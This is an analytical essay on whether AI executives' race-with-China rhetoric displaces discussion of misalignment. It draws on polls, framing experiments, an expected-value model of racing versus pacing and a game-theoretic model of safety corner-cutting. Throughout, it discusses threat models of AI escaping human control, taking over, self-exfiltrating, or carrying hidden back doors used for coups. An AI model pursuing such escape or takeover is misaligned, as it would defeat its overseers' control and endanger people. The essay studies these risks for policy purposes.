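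In *OpenAI #11*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's submission jingoistic but relays the defence that the administration had asked how America could get ahead and stay ahead. He also praises OpenAI's recent publications on alignment, including its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Someone who counted words only in those technical documents would probably conclude that OpenAI cared a great deal about alignment and hardly thought about China.

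A fair count would therefore compare documents of the same kind, written for the same audience. The consultation offers one such set. The government published 10,068 responses to it, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all answered the same questions at about the same time. Their replies could show which company said most about misalignment, but a researcher would need similar documents from earlier years to tell whether any of them used to say more.

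A word count would need search terms chosen as carefully as the documents, because executives use different words for misalignment. Amodei writes about "autonomy risk", and Altman spoke in 2023 of models that "self-exfiltrate". Someone would also have to read samples of the passages the search found and of those it missed.

### When the share falls and the number doesn't

A count can also mislead if it reports only shares. Suppose an executive mentions AI risks 100 times in one year, and 10 of those mentions are about misalignment. The table shows two possible second years. All the numbers are invented.

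| Invented year | Misalignment | Race with China | Other risks | Total | Misalignment's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 | 20 | 70 | 100 | 10% |
| Second year, race talk added | 10 | 120 | 70 | 200 | 5% |
| Second year, race talk substituted | 5 | 25 | 70 | 100 | 5% |

Misalignment's share halves in both versions of the second year, so a reader who sees only the shares cannot tell which one happened. In one version, the executive talks about misalignment as often as before and adds a lot about China. In the other, five mentions of China replace five mentions of misalignment.

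In CSET's first study, the number of articles that used the competition frame grew over the period, but their share of AI articles peaked in 2015. A journalist could have accurately reported either that race talk was spreading or that it had passed its peak.

Raw counts can also mislead. If an executive gives twice as many speeches in a year but still mentions misalignment ten times, the average speech mentions it half as often. Counting mentions per thousand words would correct for this. Shares are more informative for a five-minute opening statement to Congress, which can't double in length, than for a year of podcasts.

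### Polls on the lead and the rules

In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, surveyed a nationally representative sample of American adults. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 per cent wanted the government to "maintain rules" on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing those rules. The other 11 per cent were unsure. Support for the rules was 88 per cent among Democrats and 79 per cent among both Republicans and independents.

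In the same survey, 85 per cent agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was under way, and 79 per cent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If Gallup asked everyone this last question and the one about rules, at least 59 per cent must have wanted both a US lead and the rules, because groups of 79 and 80 per cent overlap by at least that much.

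Gallup's wording probably increased support for the rules. "Maintain" suggests protections that people already have, and few people would volunteer to give up data security. Gallup also described the downside as slower development, which sounds less serious than falling behind China. It did not ask which rules people wanted, so someone worried about stolen bank details could have chosen the same answer as someone worried about AI escaping control.

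The polling firm Change Research did mention China in its survey of 2,702 registered voters, conducted from 3 to 7 April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead over China as a result. Republicans were less enthusiastic about regulation than other voters, but more of them wanted it than opposed it.

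In March 2025 the firm surveyed 2,299 registered voters. Most wanted stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive, and most also supported keeping the American lead and slowing China's AI development. Swartz concludes that voters want both the lead and safety, but that most choose safety when they can't have both.

People can also accept the race without favouring deregulation. In January 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours AI regulation, polled 1,228 people on how the United States could keep its lead over China. AIPI (2025) found that 45 per cent preferred to slow China down with export controls and security requirements, 25 per cent preferred to speed America up with subsidies and limits on regulation, and 30 per cent were not sure. Republicans chose the controls by 45 to 27, close to the overall margin. Transformer's *Americans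 overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that when respondents to the same poll were asked to choose between a ban on developing more powerful AI and no regulation, 48 per cent chose the ban and 18 per cent chose no regulation.

AIPI would have welcomed these results, and so would the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative groups whose members' jobs are threatened by AI. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), published by Semafor, describes a poll the campaign commissioned, in which more people supported AI guardrails than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. Gallup's partner, Schmidt's group, is a more reassuring sponsor. It grew out of a commission that had warned about China's progress in AI, so it had no obvious reason to hope that people would put rules ahead of speed.

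Other polls asked only about the lead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that 43 per cent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Another 34 per cent called it somewhat important, which brings the total to 77 per cent, close to Gallup's 79. Fifty-four per cent of Republicans thought it extremely or very important, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats, and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to think so as people under 30.

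RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of US leadership at six or more out of ten. The same share rated their concern about a Chinese lead that highly. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about China. RAND infers that the worry is about China in general and has little to do with AI. If so, executives who mention China are appealing to a worry their listeners had before they knew anything about AI.

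America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, advised readers that the Chinese threat "can soften support for restrictions" on AI. Its survey found that a plurality of Americans thought Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to their safety than rapid AI development at home, though the group acknowledged that only a minority favoured rapid development. Someone can think China the greater danger and still want American AI companies to follow safety rules, so the result is weaker evidence of opposition to such rules than it first appears.

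### Experiments on race framing

A poll can show that people want both things, but finding out whether hearing about a race changes what they want takes an experiment that shows different messages to randomly chosen groups. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes one from several years before ChatGPT. Everyone read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles. The first quoted a security official and said America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk and said the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

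The researchers then asked people whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. They also asked whether people agreed that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

Support for cooperating with China was almost unrelated to support for spending more on military AI, with a correlation of -0.05. Most of the articles changed little, including the one about staying ahead. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent. Its readers were also more likely to see cooperation and military investment as alternatives. Americans apparently did not see competition and cooperation as conflicting until someone explained how one might endanger the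 other.

The experiment can't show the effect of race framing itself, because everyone, including the people who read no article, first read about an arms race. It also measured views on military spending and cooperation but not on regulating AI companies. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a more recent experiment in seven countries that varied the features of proposed AI rules but did not vary talk of a race. In its survey questions, support for regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States, which counts against the idea that the Chinese public is less interested in AI rules than the American public.

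A limited search found no large experiment that varied race framing and measured support for AI regulation or a slowdown. Gallup could easily run one by asking half its sample its question about rules and speed, and asking the other half the same question with an added sentence about losing the lead to China. Comparing the existing Gallup and Change Research polls wouldn't isolate the effect of race framing, because they used different wording in different years, and one sampled all adults while the other sampled registered voters.

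## Whether one can hold both fears

Most people in these polls wanted both an American lead and safety rules, and most chose the rules when they had to pick. Executives who say they fear both an authoritarian victory and uncontrolled AI face a similar choice, because going faster to prevent the first may make the second more likely. A short calculation shows that the two fears are consistent, and also shows what an executive has to tell an audience before anyone can check the conclusion.

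### Racing or pacing

Suppose that one country, or Amodei's coalition acting as one, must choose between racing and pacing. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. There are three possible outcomes:

- People keep control of AI and democracies lead, which has a value of 1.
- People lose control of AI, which has a value of 0.
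- People keep control and an authoritarian state leads, which has a value of *a*, somewhere between 0 and 1.

Let *r* be the chance of losing control, and *w* the chance that democracies lead if people keep control. The expected value of a policy, meaning the average value of its outcomes weighted by how likely they are, is then

(1 − *r*)(*w* + (1 − *w*)*a*)

The first bracket is the chance that people keep control. The second is how good the world is, on average, if they do.

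The lower someone sets *a*, the more they dread an authoritarian victory. A person who sets it at 0.2 has a very dark view of authoritarian rule, and would be indifferent between a certain authoritarian win and a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of the good outcome and an 80 per cent chance of losing control. A person who sets it at 0.6 would want at least a 60 per cent chance of the good outcome before taking the gamble.

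In the example below, which uses invented numbers, racing gives democracies a 90 per cent chance of leading if people keep control, compared with 70 per cent for pacing. But racing also raises the risk of losing control from 10 to 20 per cent.

| | Racing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that people lose control | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that democracies lead | 72% | 63% |
| Chance that an authoritarian state leads | 8% | 27% |
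| Expected value if *a* = 0.2 | 0.736 | 0.684 |
| Expected value if *a* = 0.6 | 0.768 | 0.792 |

Racing is better for the person who fears authoritarian rule more, and pacing is better for the one who fears it less. The two policies tie when *a* is about 0.47. Two people can therefore fear both dangers, agree about every probability and still support opposite policies without inconsistency. But someone who accepted these probabilities, set *a* at 0.6 and campaigned for racing would be inconsistent.

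The answer also depends heavily on how much risk racing adds. If *a* is 0.2 and the figures for pacing stay the same, racing is better only while its risk of losing control is below about 26 per cent. If *a* is 0.6, the limit is 17.5 per cent. Even someone who thought an authoritarian win as bad as losing control would have to reject racing once its risk of losing control passed 30 per cent. Only people who think an authoritarian win is worse would accept a higher risk. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in the passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

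The two doctrines in Amadori and colleagues disagree about control, and so about the value of *r*. The dominance doctrine puts *r* near zero, so racing is better for anyone who prefers a democratic lead at all, provided it makes that lead more likely. The extinction doctrine puts *r* near one, so it hardly matters who leads.

Amadori and colleagues find that many experts hold neither extreme view. Aschenbrenner is their clearest example of the dominance doctrine, but he also wrote that superintelligent systems might at some point "conspire to cut out the humans" unless researchers solve alignment. Many people on the other side accept that states will compete for dominance, and argue that this makes losing control more likely. Two of the four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, but this finding doesn't particularly help that campaign.

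Speakers who argue for racing rarely say what they think *r* is. Altman ignored the possibility of misalignment in his 2024 op-ed. Hegseth weighed misalignment against losing the race in his order, but estimated neither risk. Amodei has come closest to giving a figure. Amadori and colleagues quote him saying on a podcast that the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" might be between 10 and 25 per cent.

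Even that doesn't settle the choice. Amodei's figure could include catastrophes other than losing control, and it is a single range, while the formula requires separate risks for racing and pacing. If pacing did not reduce the danger, a 25 per cent risk would be no reason to slow down. If pacing cut the risk to 10 per cent, as in the example, racing with a 25 per cent risk would be only slightly better, at 0.690 to 0.684, for someone who set *a* at 0.2. If racing carried a 26 per cent risk, pacing would be better.

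### A rival's accidents, a war and a bad winner

The formula uses a single probability of losing control, although that probability may depend on who is ahead. Suppose that democracies pace, an authoritarian state takes the lead, and that state then has a further 30 per cent chance of losing control of its own AI. Its lead is then worth less, because it may end in disaster for everyone. For the person who set *a* at 0.6, racing becomes the better policy, by 0.754 to 0.743. Any further risk above about 21 per cent would also make racing better.

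The formula also gives a democratic lead a value of 1, whatever the winner does with it. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. Amadori and colleagues describe "snap coups", in which the people in charge of such a system, or an engineer who had hidden a back door in it, overthrow the government. These dangers are serious, but they affect the comparison less than one might expect, because democracies have a good chance of leading under either policy. For someone who sets *a* at 0.2, the value of a democratic lead would have to fall to about 0.42 before pacing was better.

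War could affect it more. It is one of the three dangers in the "triple risk" that Rendall and colleagues set out in October 2026. The others are that the United States might lose the race and that everyone might lose control of AI, both of which are already in the formula. They give several ways in which a race could lead to war:

- Military AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear state might let a machine decide when to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions.
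- Governments can count missiles but can't easily count AI capability, so each side might go to war expecting to win.
- A state that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage might attack first, as states have done before when they feared a shift in power.
- Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and a race would raise the stakes in the dispute over the island.

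Rendall and colleagues have doubts about how likely preventive war is, since policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack.

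They don't estimate the probability of war. In the example where racing was better by 0.736 to 0.684, racing would become the worse choice if it added a chance of war of just over 7 per cent and war were as bad as losing control. If war were less destructive than that, the added chance would have to be higher.

Finally, the formula treats the choice as one country's alone, with fixed chances, although a rival may speed up or slow down in response.

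### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark thinks the risk of losing control of AI is so high that other considerations hardly matter. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), whose subtitle calls Amodei's entente a delusion, he says his objection holds whatever a reader's ethical or geopolitical preferences. He distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively as soon as either crosses the finish line. He considers the race to AGI a suicide race because he thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

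He gives several reasons. Controlling such systems has proved harder than many researchers expected, and the leading companies spend much less on it than on making AI more capable. Most alignment work teaches language models not to say bad things, which may leave whatever goals they have unchanged. He compares this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expects the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other tools, and says that research on controlling such hybrids has barely begun. He adds that if the West scales up quickly, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety.

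If the risk of losing control were 95 per cent, the expected value of racing would be at most 0.05, and views of the Chinese Communist Party would hardly matter. Tegmark can leave geopolitics out only because he assumes a risk about that high, but he doesn't establish such a figure. He calls it highly unlikely that anyone will find a way to control AGI in time, based on his knowledge of a field his research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has worked in since 2017. Other well-informed people disagree. One commenter on the post, who had written a plan for aligning AI agents built on language models, thought the available plans were good enough that this was "not clearly a suicide race".

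Tegmark and Amodei agree that AI much smarter than people could take over if developers failed to control it. They disagree about how likely that failure is, which is a factual question. Someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent may be wrong, but Tegmark hasn't shown that such a person is inconsistent.

Tegmark's alternative is for each country to develop "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. Each government would ban AGI until its developers could show, with numbers, that it was safe, just as makers of jet engines already have to show a failure rate below 0.0001 per cent an hour. He thinks the United States and China would do this out of self-interest, because neither government wants a domestic company to build something that could overthrow it. The two countries could then make their rules compatible and press others to follow. He thinks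 tool AI would bring most of the benefits, so people could wait a couple of decades for AGI.

Commenters on this plan objected that Tegmark defines tool AI as controllable, so the label doesn't help anyone decide whether a given system qualifies. They also argued that a powerful, controllable assistant might help someone build an uncontrollable AI. And as algorithms and chips improve, building AGI will take less computing power, so governments would have to police smaller and smaller computers. One commenter expected ordinary personal computers to be powerful enough within about ten years.

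His claim about self-interest is also weaker than he suggests. A government might think the risk worth taking if it believed that losing control was fairly unlikely, or no worse than a rival's victory. It could also require safety tests for consumer products while its military built AGI in secret. One commenter argued that the plan would work only if the two sides trusted each other or both knew that AGI was probably uncontrollable.

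Another commenter observed that racing could be rational even if an AI takeover was likely, as long as the rival was going to race anyway. The formula supports this. Suppose the risk of losing control is 80 per cent whatever the United States does, and that if people keep control, the United States has a 90 per cent chance of leading if it races and a 10 per cent chance if it holds back. If *a* is 0.2, racing is worth 0.184 and holding back 0.056. Both values are terrible, but racing is worth about three times as much. When asked what he would do if China refused to cooperate, Tegmark replied that neither country needed an agreement, since each had its own reasons to hold back. That doesn't answer the question, which was about what to do if China disagreed.

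### The case against racing, on its own terms

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start by granting much of what supporters of racing believe. They identify four assumptions:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
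4. Some other country is racing already, or probably will.

Control appears in this list only as a condition in the second assumption. Someone could accept all four assumptions without having a view on whether the winner would keep control, which helps explain why speeches about the race so often leave out that question.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a country's own interests, so their argument doesn't depend on readers caring about people elsewhere. They describe five ways in which AGI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. A misaligned system could take over. Whoever controlled an aligned system could use it to dominate the world. A frightened rival could start a preventive war. Rapid changes could disrupt one part of society after another until it collapsed. People could gradually hand their power to obedient machines. Solving alignment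 would deal directly with only the first of these, so a country that won the race with a perfectly obedient AGI would still face most of the dangers. The other four need laws and treaties, which take time to agree.

They also argue that racing undermines the safety research that supporters of racing rely on. They borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer has a "safety range", the most capable AI it can handle safely, and a "capability frontier", the most capable AI it has built. The developer is safe while the range stays ahead of the frontier. Testing can show that the frontier is about to overtake the range, but this helps only if the developer can stop, which is hard to do in a race.

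Supporters of racing can reasonably reply that safety researchers need the newest models, because results from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones and capable AI may do some of the research itself. If so, slowing AI down would slow safety research as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it, so they know less at every stage. This is a good answer if researchers would keep learning from each generation during the extra time, but a weaker one if they learn what they can from a model in a few weeks.

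Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express their conclusions as payoffs for two countries. Only the order of the numbers matters. The table shows one country's payoff in each situation and how the payoffs change with each added objection.

| What happens | As supporters of racing see it | With the dangers of a race added | With doubts about a decisive lead added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
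| This country races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first version, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that this is no longer true in the last version, because a country gains nothing by racing alone. That is correct, but a country looking only at the last column could still never do worse by racing than by holding back. If the rival holds back, the two choices are equally good, and if the rival races, racing is better by 1 to 0.

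Their case therefore depends on racing making the rival more likely to race, which the table doesn't include. A country that races may lead a rival that would have held back to race too, and so cut its own payoff from 3 to 1. They also mention that human extinction, which the table leaves out, could be much worse than a rival's dominance. If it is, the payoff when both race might belong below zero, and holding back would be better even against a rival that raced.

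Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that a country could find other ways to stop its rival. One is the deterrence proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in which each power threatens to sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but that it could escalate into nuclear war and couldn't stop algorithms from improving. They prefer agreements with inspections and strong penalties, though they admit that few concrete proposals exist for penalties that would work.

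### If the careful developer drops out

The strongest defence of racing starts from the premise that AGI is dangerous. On this view, if somebody is going to build it anyway, a careful developer that drops out leaves the decisions about safety to a less careful one without reducing the danger. The careful developer should therefore stay ahead and use its influence, and the time its lead gives it, to make the technology safe. Aschenbrenner thought a clear American lead would also persuade rivals to negotiate. Once they saw that they could not win, the United States could offer to leave them alone and share the peaceful benefits in return for rules on safety and on the spread of superintelligence.

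Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, accept part of the reasoning. They write that the "unilateralist's curse" may apply, in which several parties can each take a risky step and the least cautious one decides the outcome for everyone. One country's caution would then not protect against another's recklessness. In the example, someone who set *a* at 0.6 preferred pacing unless the rival's own chance of losing control exceeded about 21 per cent. Anyone who expects the next developer to be that reckless has a reason to stay in front, even without much worry about authoritarian rule.

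But the curse also weakens this defence. If the least cautious party decides the outcome, finishing first isn't enough, because the reckless developer can still build its own AGI a year later. The winner would have to stop everyone else, either by agreement, which requires a cooperative rival, or by force, which requires a decisive strategic advantage. Trying to gain that advantage could provoke the preventive war that Rendall and colleagues fear.

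Getting far enough ahead would also be difficult. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with numbered levels of AI capability. A country at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15, but it might not be able to dominate one at level 29. Rivals can steal model weights, and no AI company can yet reliably keep out a determined state. They can also train their own models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation). A country that saw itself about to lose could sabotage the leader's data centres. Recursive self-improvement might let the leader pull away before any of this happened, but moving that fast would also make it most likely to lose control of its AI.

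Racing puts pressure on even a careful developer to cut corners, so it may not stay careful, as the argument for entering the race for safety's sake assumes it will. Amodei tries to protect against this by calling for laws that stop companies in the democracies from racing one another, which is a better plan than relying on the good intentions of whoever is ahead.

A country might also make a less careful rival safer without racing it. No government wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues suggest publishing solutions to the alignment problem for everyone to use. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The drawback is that better-controlled AI is also more useful to an authoritarian government. Someone who feared authoritarian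 rule above all might therefore not want Beijing's AI to be more obedient, even though someone who feared misaligned AI probably would.

Even if the defence succeeds, it justifies less than its supporters often want. It is a reason to stay ahead of less careful developers, but not to go as fast as possible, because a leader could use part of its lead for safety work and still be ahead. The defence is most persuasive when the rival is close behind, known to be racing and known to be careless, and its supporters should have to give evidence for all three.

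### Believing both and saying one

A speaker can hold consistent beliefs, say nothing false and still mislead an audience. Suppose an executive accepts the probabilities in the example and sets *a* at 0.2, so he can consistently prefer racing. He gives a speech about how racing would improve the odds of a democratic lead and doesn't mention losing control. One of his listeners fears authoritarian rule less and sets *a* at 0.6. She doesn't consider loss of control either, so racing looks better to her, by 0.96 to 0.88. If he had told her that the risk of losing control was 20 per cent with racing and 10 per cent with pacing, she would have disagreed with him and preferred pacing, by 0.792 to 0.768.

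How much this omission matters depends on what the speaker is asking for. Export controls are supposed to make a democratic lead more likely without making AI at home any harder to control, so someone arguing for them can reasonably talk mostly about China, though he should still mention that they might provoke Beijing. Faster scaling or fewer tests before release could raise the risk of losing control of AI, so a speaker who asks for either and mentions only China leaves out the main drawback. Altman therefore had much more reason to mention misaligned AI when he rejected prior approval at the 2025 Senate hearing than Amodei did in his 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls.

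People who warn about misaligned AI can mislead in the same way if they describe the danger of losing control but never mention what a hostile government might do with a lead. The omission matters less if loss of control is close to certain, as Tegmark believes, but many of his readers don't believe that. When a commenter suggested that some people fear lasting authoritarian rule far more than extinction, Tegmark replied that building AGI without a convincing plan to control it would still be crazy. He expected both countries to keep improving AI they could control, while nuclear weapons deterred each from trying to conquer the other. That argument would have been useful in the post itself.

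An omission does less harm if the audience already knows about the other danger. By 2025 most senators had probably heard that some experts thought AI could escape control, so Altman was not hiding that danger's existence from them. But they could not have known how likely he thought it was, or how much he thought prior approval would reduce the risk. Amodei gave his estimate of 10 to 25 per cent on a podcast, where few of the legislators voting on AI bills would have heard it. Lack of time is a poor excuse for leaving the subject out of testimony, since Hegseth's order compared the two dangers in a single sentence.

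## Game models of a race and the effect of calling it one

The formula for choosing between racing and pacing treats a country's risk of losing control as a fixed number. In a race, part of that risk depends on the other side, because a developer who expects rivals to cut corners has more reason to cut them too. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can be used to calculate how far the corner-cutting goes and what happens if speeches make each side more afraid that the other will win.

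### How a follower limits the leader's safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out the model that later researchers build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and the race ends.
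- The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds.

The letter *e* stands for a team's enmity, which is 0 if the team doesn't care who succeeds and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The payoff 1 − *e* has the same role as *a* in the choice between racing and pacing, so someone who set *a* at 0.6 has an enmity of 0.4.

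Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The follower can respond to the leader's safety level, *s*, in two ways:

1. It can let the leader win. The leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, so the follower's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
2. It can undercut the leader. To win, it must set its own safety just below *s* − *d*, so its expected payoff is almost *s* − *d*.

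The follower gains by undercutting if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore keep its safety as high as *d*/*e* (or 1, if *d*/*e* is more than 1) without tempting the follower to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula.

If the leader's capability lead, *d*, is 0.2 and the enmity between the teams, *e*, is 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.5. A leader who chose 0.6 would lose, because the follower's expected payoff would be 0.36 if it let the leader win and nearly 0.4 if it won by choosing a lower safety level. If *e* rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster goes from 50 to 80 per cent, although neither team's technology has changed.

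Less safe outcomes can also be stable. If the leader expects the follower to cut more corners than the follower would want to if it won, the leader has to cut more corners too. The paper's answer is the safest of these outcomes, so with an enmity of 0.4 the leader's safety could be between 0.2 and 0.5.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the overall chance of disaster when teams' capabilities vary at random. They compared teams that know everyone's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know nobody's. They thought the last case was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

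The table applies their formulas to a case where capabilities can differ by up to twice what a team gains by dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

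Wherever there is any risk, enmity raises it, and in this example so does adding teams. Information also raises it, which surprised the researchers. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, but it knows that doing so would be an unnecessary risk if it were going to win anyway.

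These results have exceptions. If capability matters less and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams lowers the risk. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat many others.

This model leaves out the risk that secrecy could lead to war between rivals who can't judge each other's AI. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also make it harder to build trust. They recommend reducing enmity by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

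### Race talk and enmity

An executive who says that a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe is asking listeners to raise *e*, the level of enmity. Altman did this when he wrote that there was "no third option" between democratic and authoritarian AI. Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, implies an *e* close to 1. If listeners believe such statements, the model predicts less safety, even if the speaker is terrified of misaligned AI and says so.

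But the model does not clearly support blaming American speeches for American corner-cutting. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, although only the follower's enmity affects the leader's choice of safety level. The leader would rather win whatever its own enmity is, and it cuts corners only because the follower might overtake it. If the Americans lead and their enmity doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 while Beijing's stays at 0.4, their safety stays at 0.5. If Beijing's enmity doubles instead, American safety falls to 0.25. When neither side knows who is ahead, each side's own enmity does affect its safety.

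The effect of a speech depends heavily on how people in Beijing interpret it. Amodei wrote of "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991". Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such language gives China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security. They may be right, but an essay by one chief executive is weak evidence of what the American government will do. Chinese officials can learn more from the chip controls and the Pentagon's budget.

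Speeches may not change many minds in America either, since most of the articles in the GovAI experiment had little effect. But the experiment didn't test officials, and race talk could matter more by giving politicians a reason to act on fears they already have.

A larger lead (*d*) offsets enmity (*e*). If *e* is 0.4, raising *d* from 0.2 to 0.3 lets the leader raise its safety from 0.5 to 0.75. This is the best argument in the model for export controls, and it is close to Amodei's case for using a lead to gain time. But if the controls doubled both the American lead and Beijing's enmity, the leader's safety would not change.

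The argument for controls also assumes that the follower is Chinese. In the full model, *d* is the gap between the two best teams, and both may be American. If a second American company is 0.05 behind the leader and has an enmity of 0.2, the leader can't keep its safety above 0.25, however far behind China is. This is why Amodei's plan needs laws against racing at home as well as chip controls.

The model also assumes that both teams know exactly how dangerous it is to cut corners. In reality, some people think misalignment is a serious risk and others think it is science fiction, so talking about it can change behaviour in ways the model leaves out. Suppose the leader knows the true risk, but the follower underestimates every risk of disaster by a fifth. The follower is then more willing to undercut, and with *d* at 0.2 and *e* at 0.4, the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the same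 drop as when the follower's enmity doubled.

Executives who stop talking about misalignment could therefore make a race more dangerous even if they never mention China. An executive who discusses both misalignment and the danger from China raises safety with the first topic and lowers it with the second, and the model can't determine which effect is larger.

The model does not imply that executives should hide a sincere fear of Chinese power, since enmity in the model is a preference and may be reasonable. But someone who also fears misalignment has a reason not to exaggerate how bad a rival's victory would be, and to tell the rival what it could still expect if it lost. Amodei's offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that join the coalition would lower Beijing's enmity if Beijing believed it.

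### Can talk of a race start one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) thought that talk of a race could do harm even before anyone was racing. They assessed the risks of this narrative separately from those of an actual race, which include cutting corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They proposed looking for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage collaboration. They saw some basis for the race talk, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced its ambition to lead.

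In 2019 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a commentary arguing that the main danger was the fear of falling behind, because the perception of a race would prompt every country to rush out unsafe AI systems. It also said there was no need to fear a robot uprising, so people can believe that race talk is self-fulfilling without worrying about misalignment.

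Whether calling the competition a race can start one depends on what kind of game the countries are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the usual argument for building AGI as having this structure, with each side reasoning that if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse. Race talk can't start a race in a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides would race anyway.

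In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other does, but would rather race if the other races. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, so each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If enough people in both capitals become convinced that the other side is racing, both sides will race, even though both would have preferred mutual restraint.

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma. They assume, as the case for racing does, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. They argue that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

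One danger is preventive war, which Rendall and colleagues also fear. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid it only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence meant, if it kept the project secret, or if its rivals thought they could win. The first removes the reason to race, and the second is unlikely. In the third, the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety. A larger *d* might therefore make the leader more careful but also make its rival more likely to attack, a risk that Armstrong and colleagues leave out.

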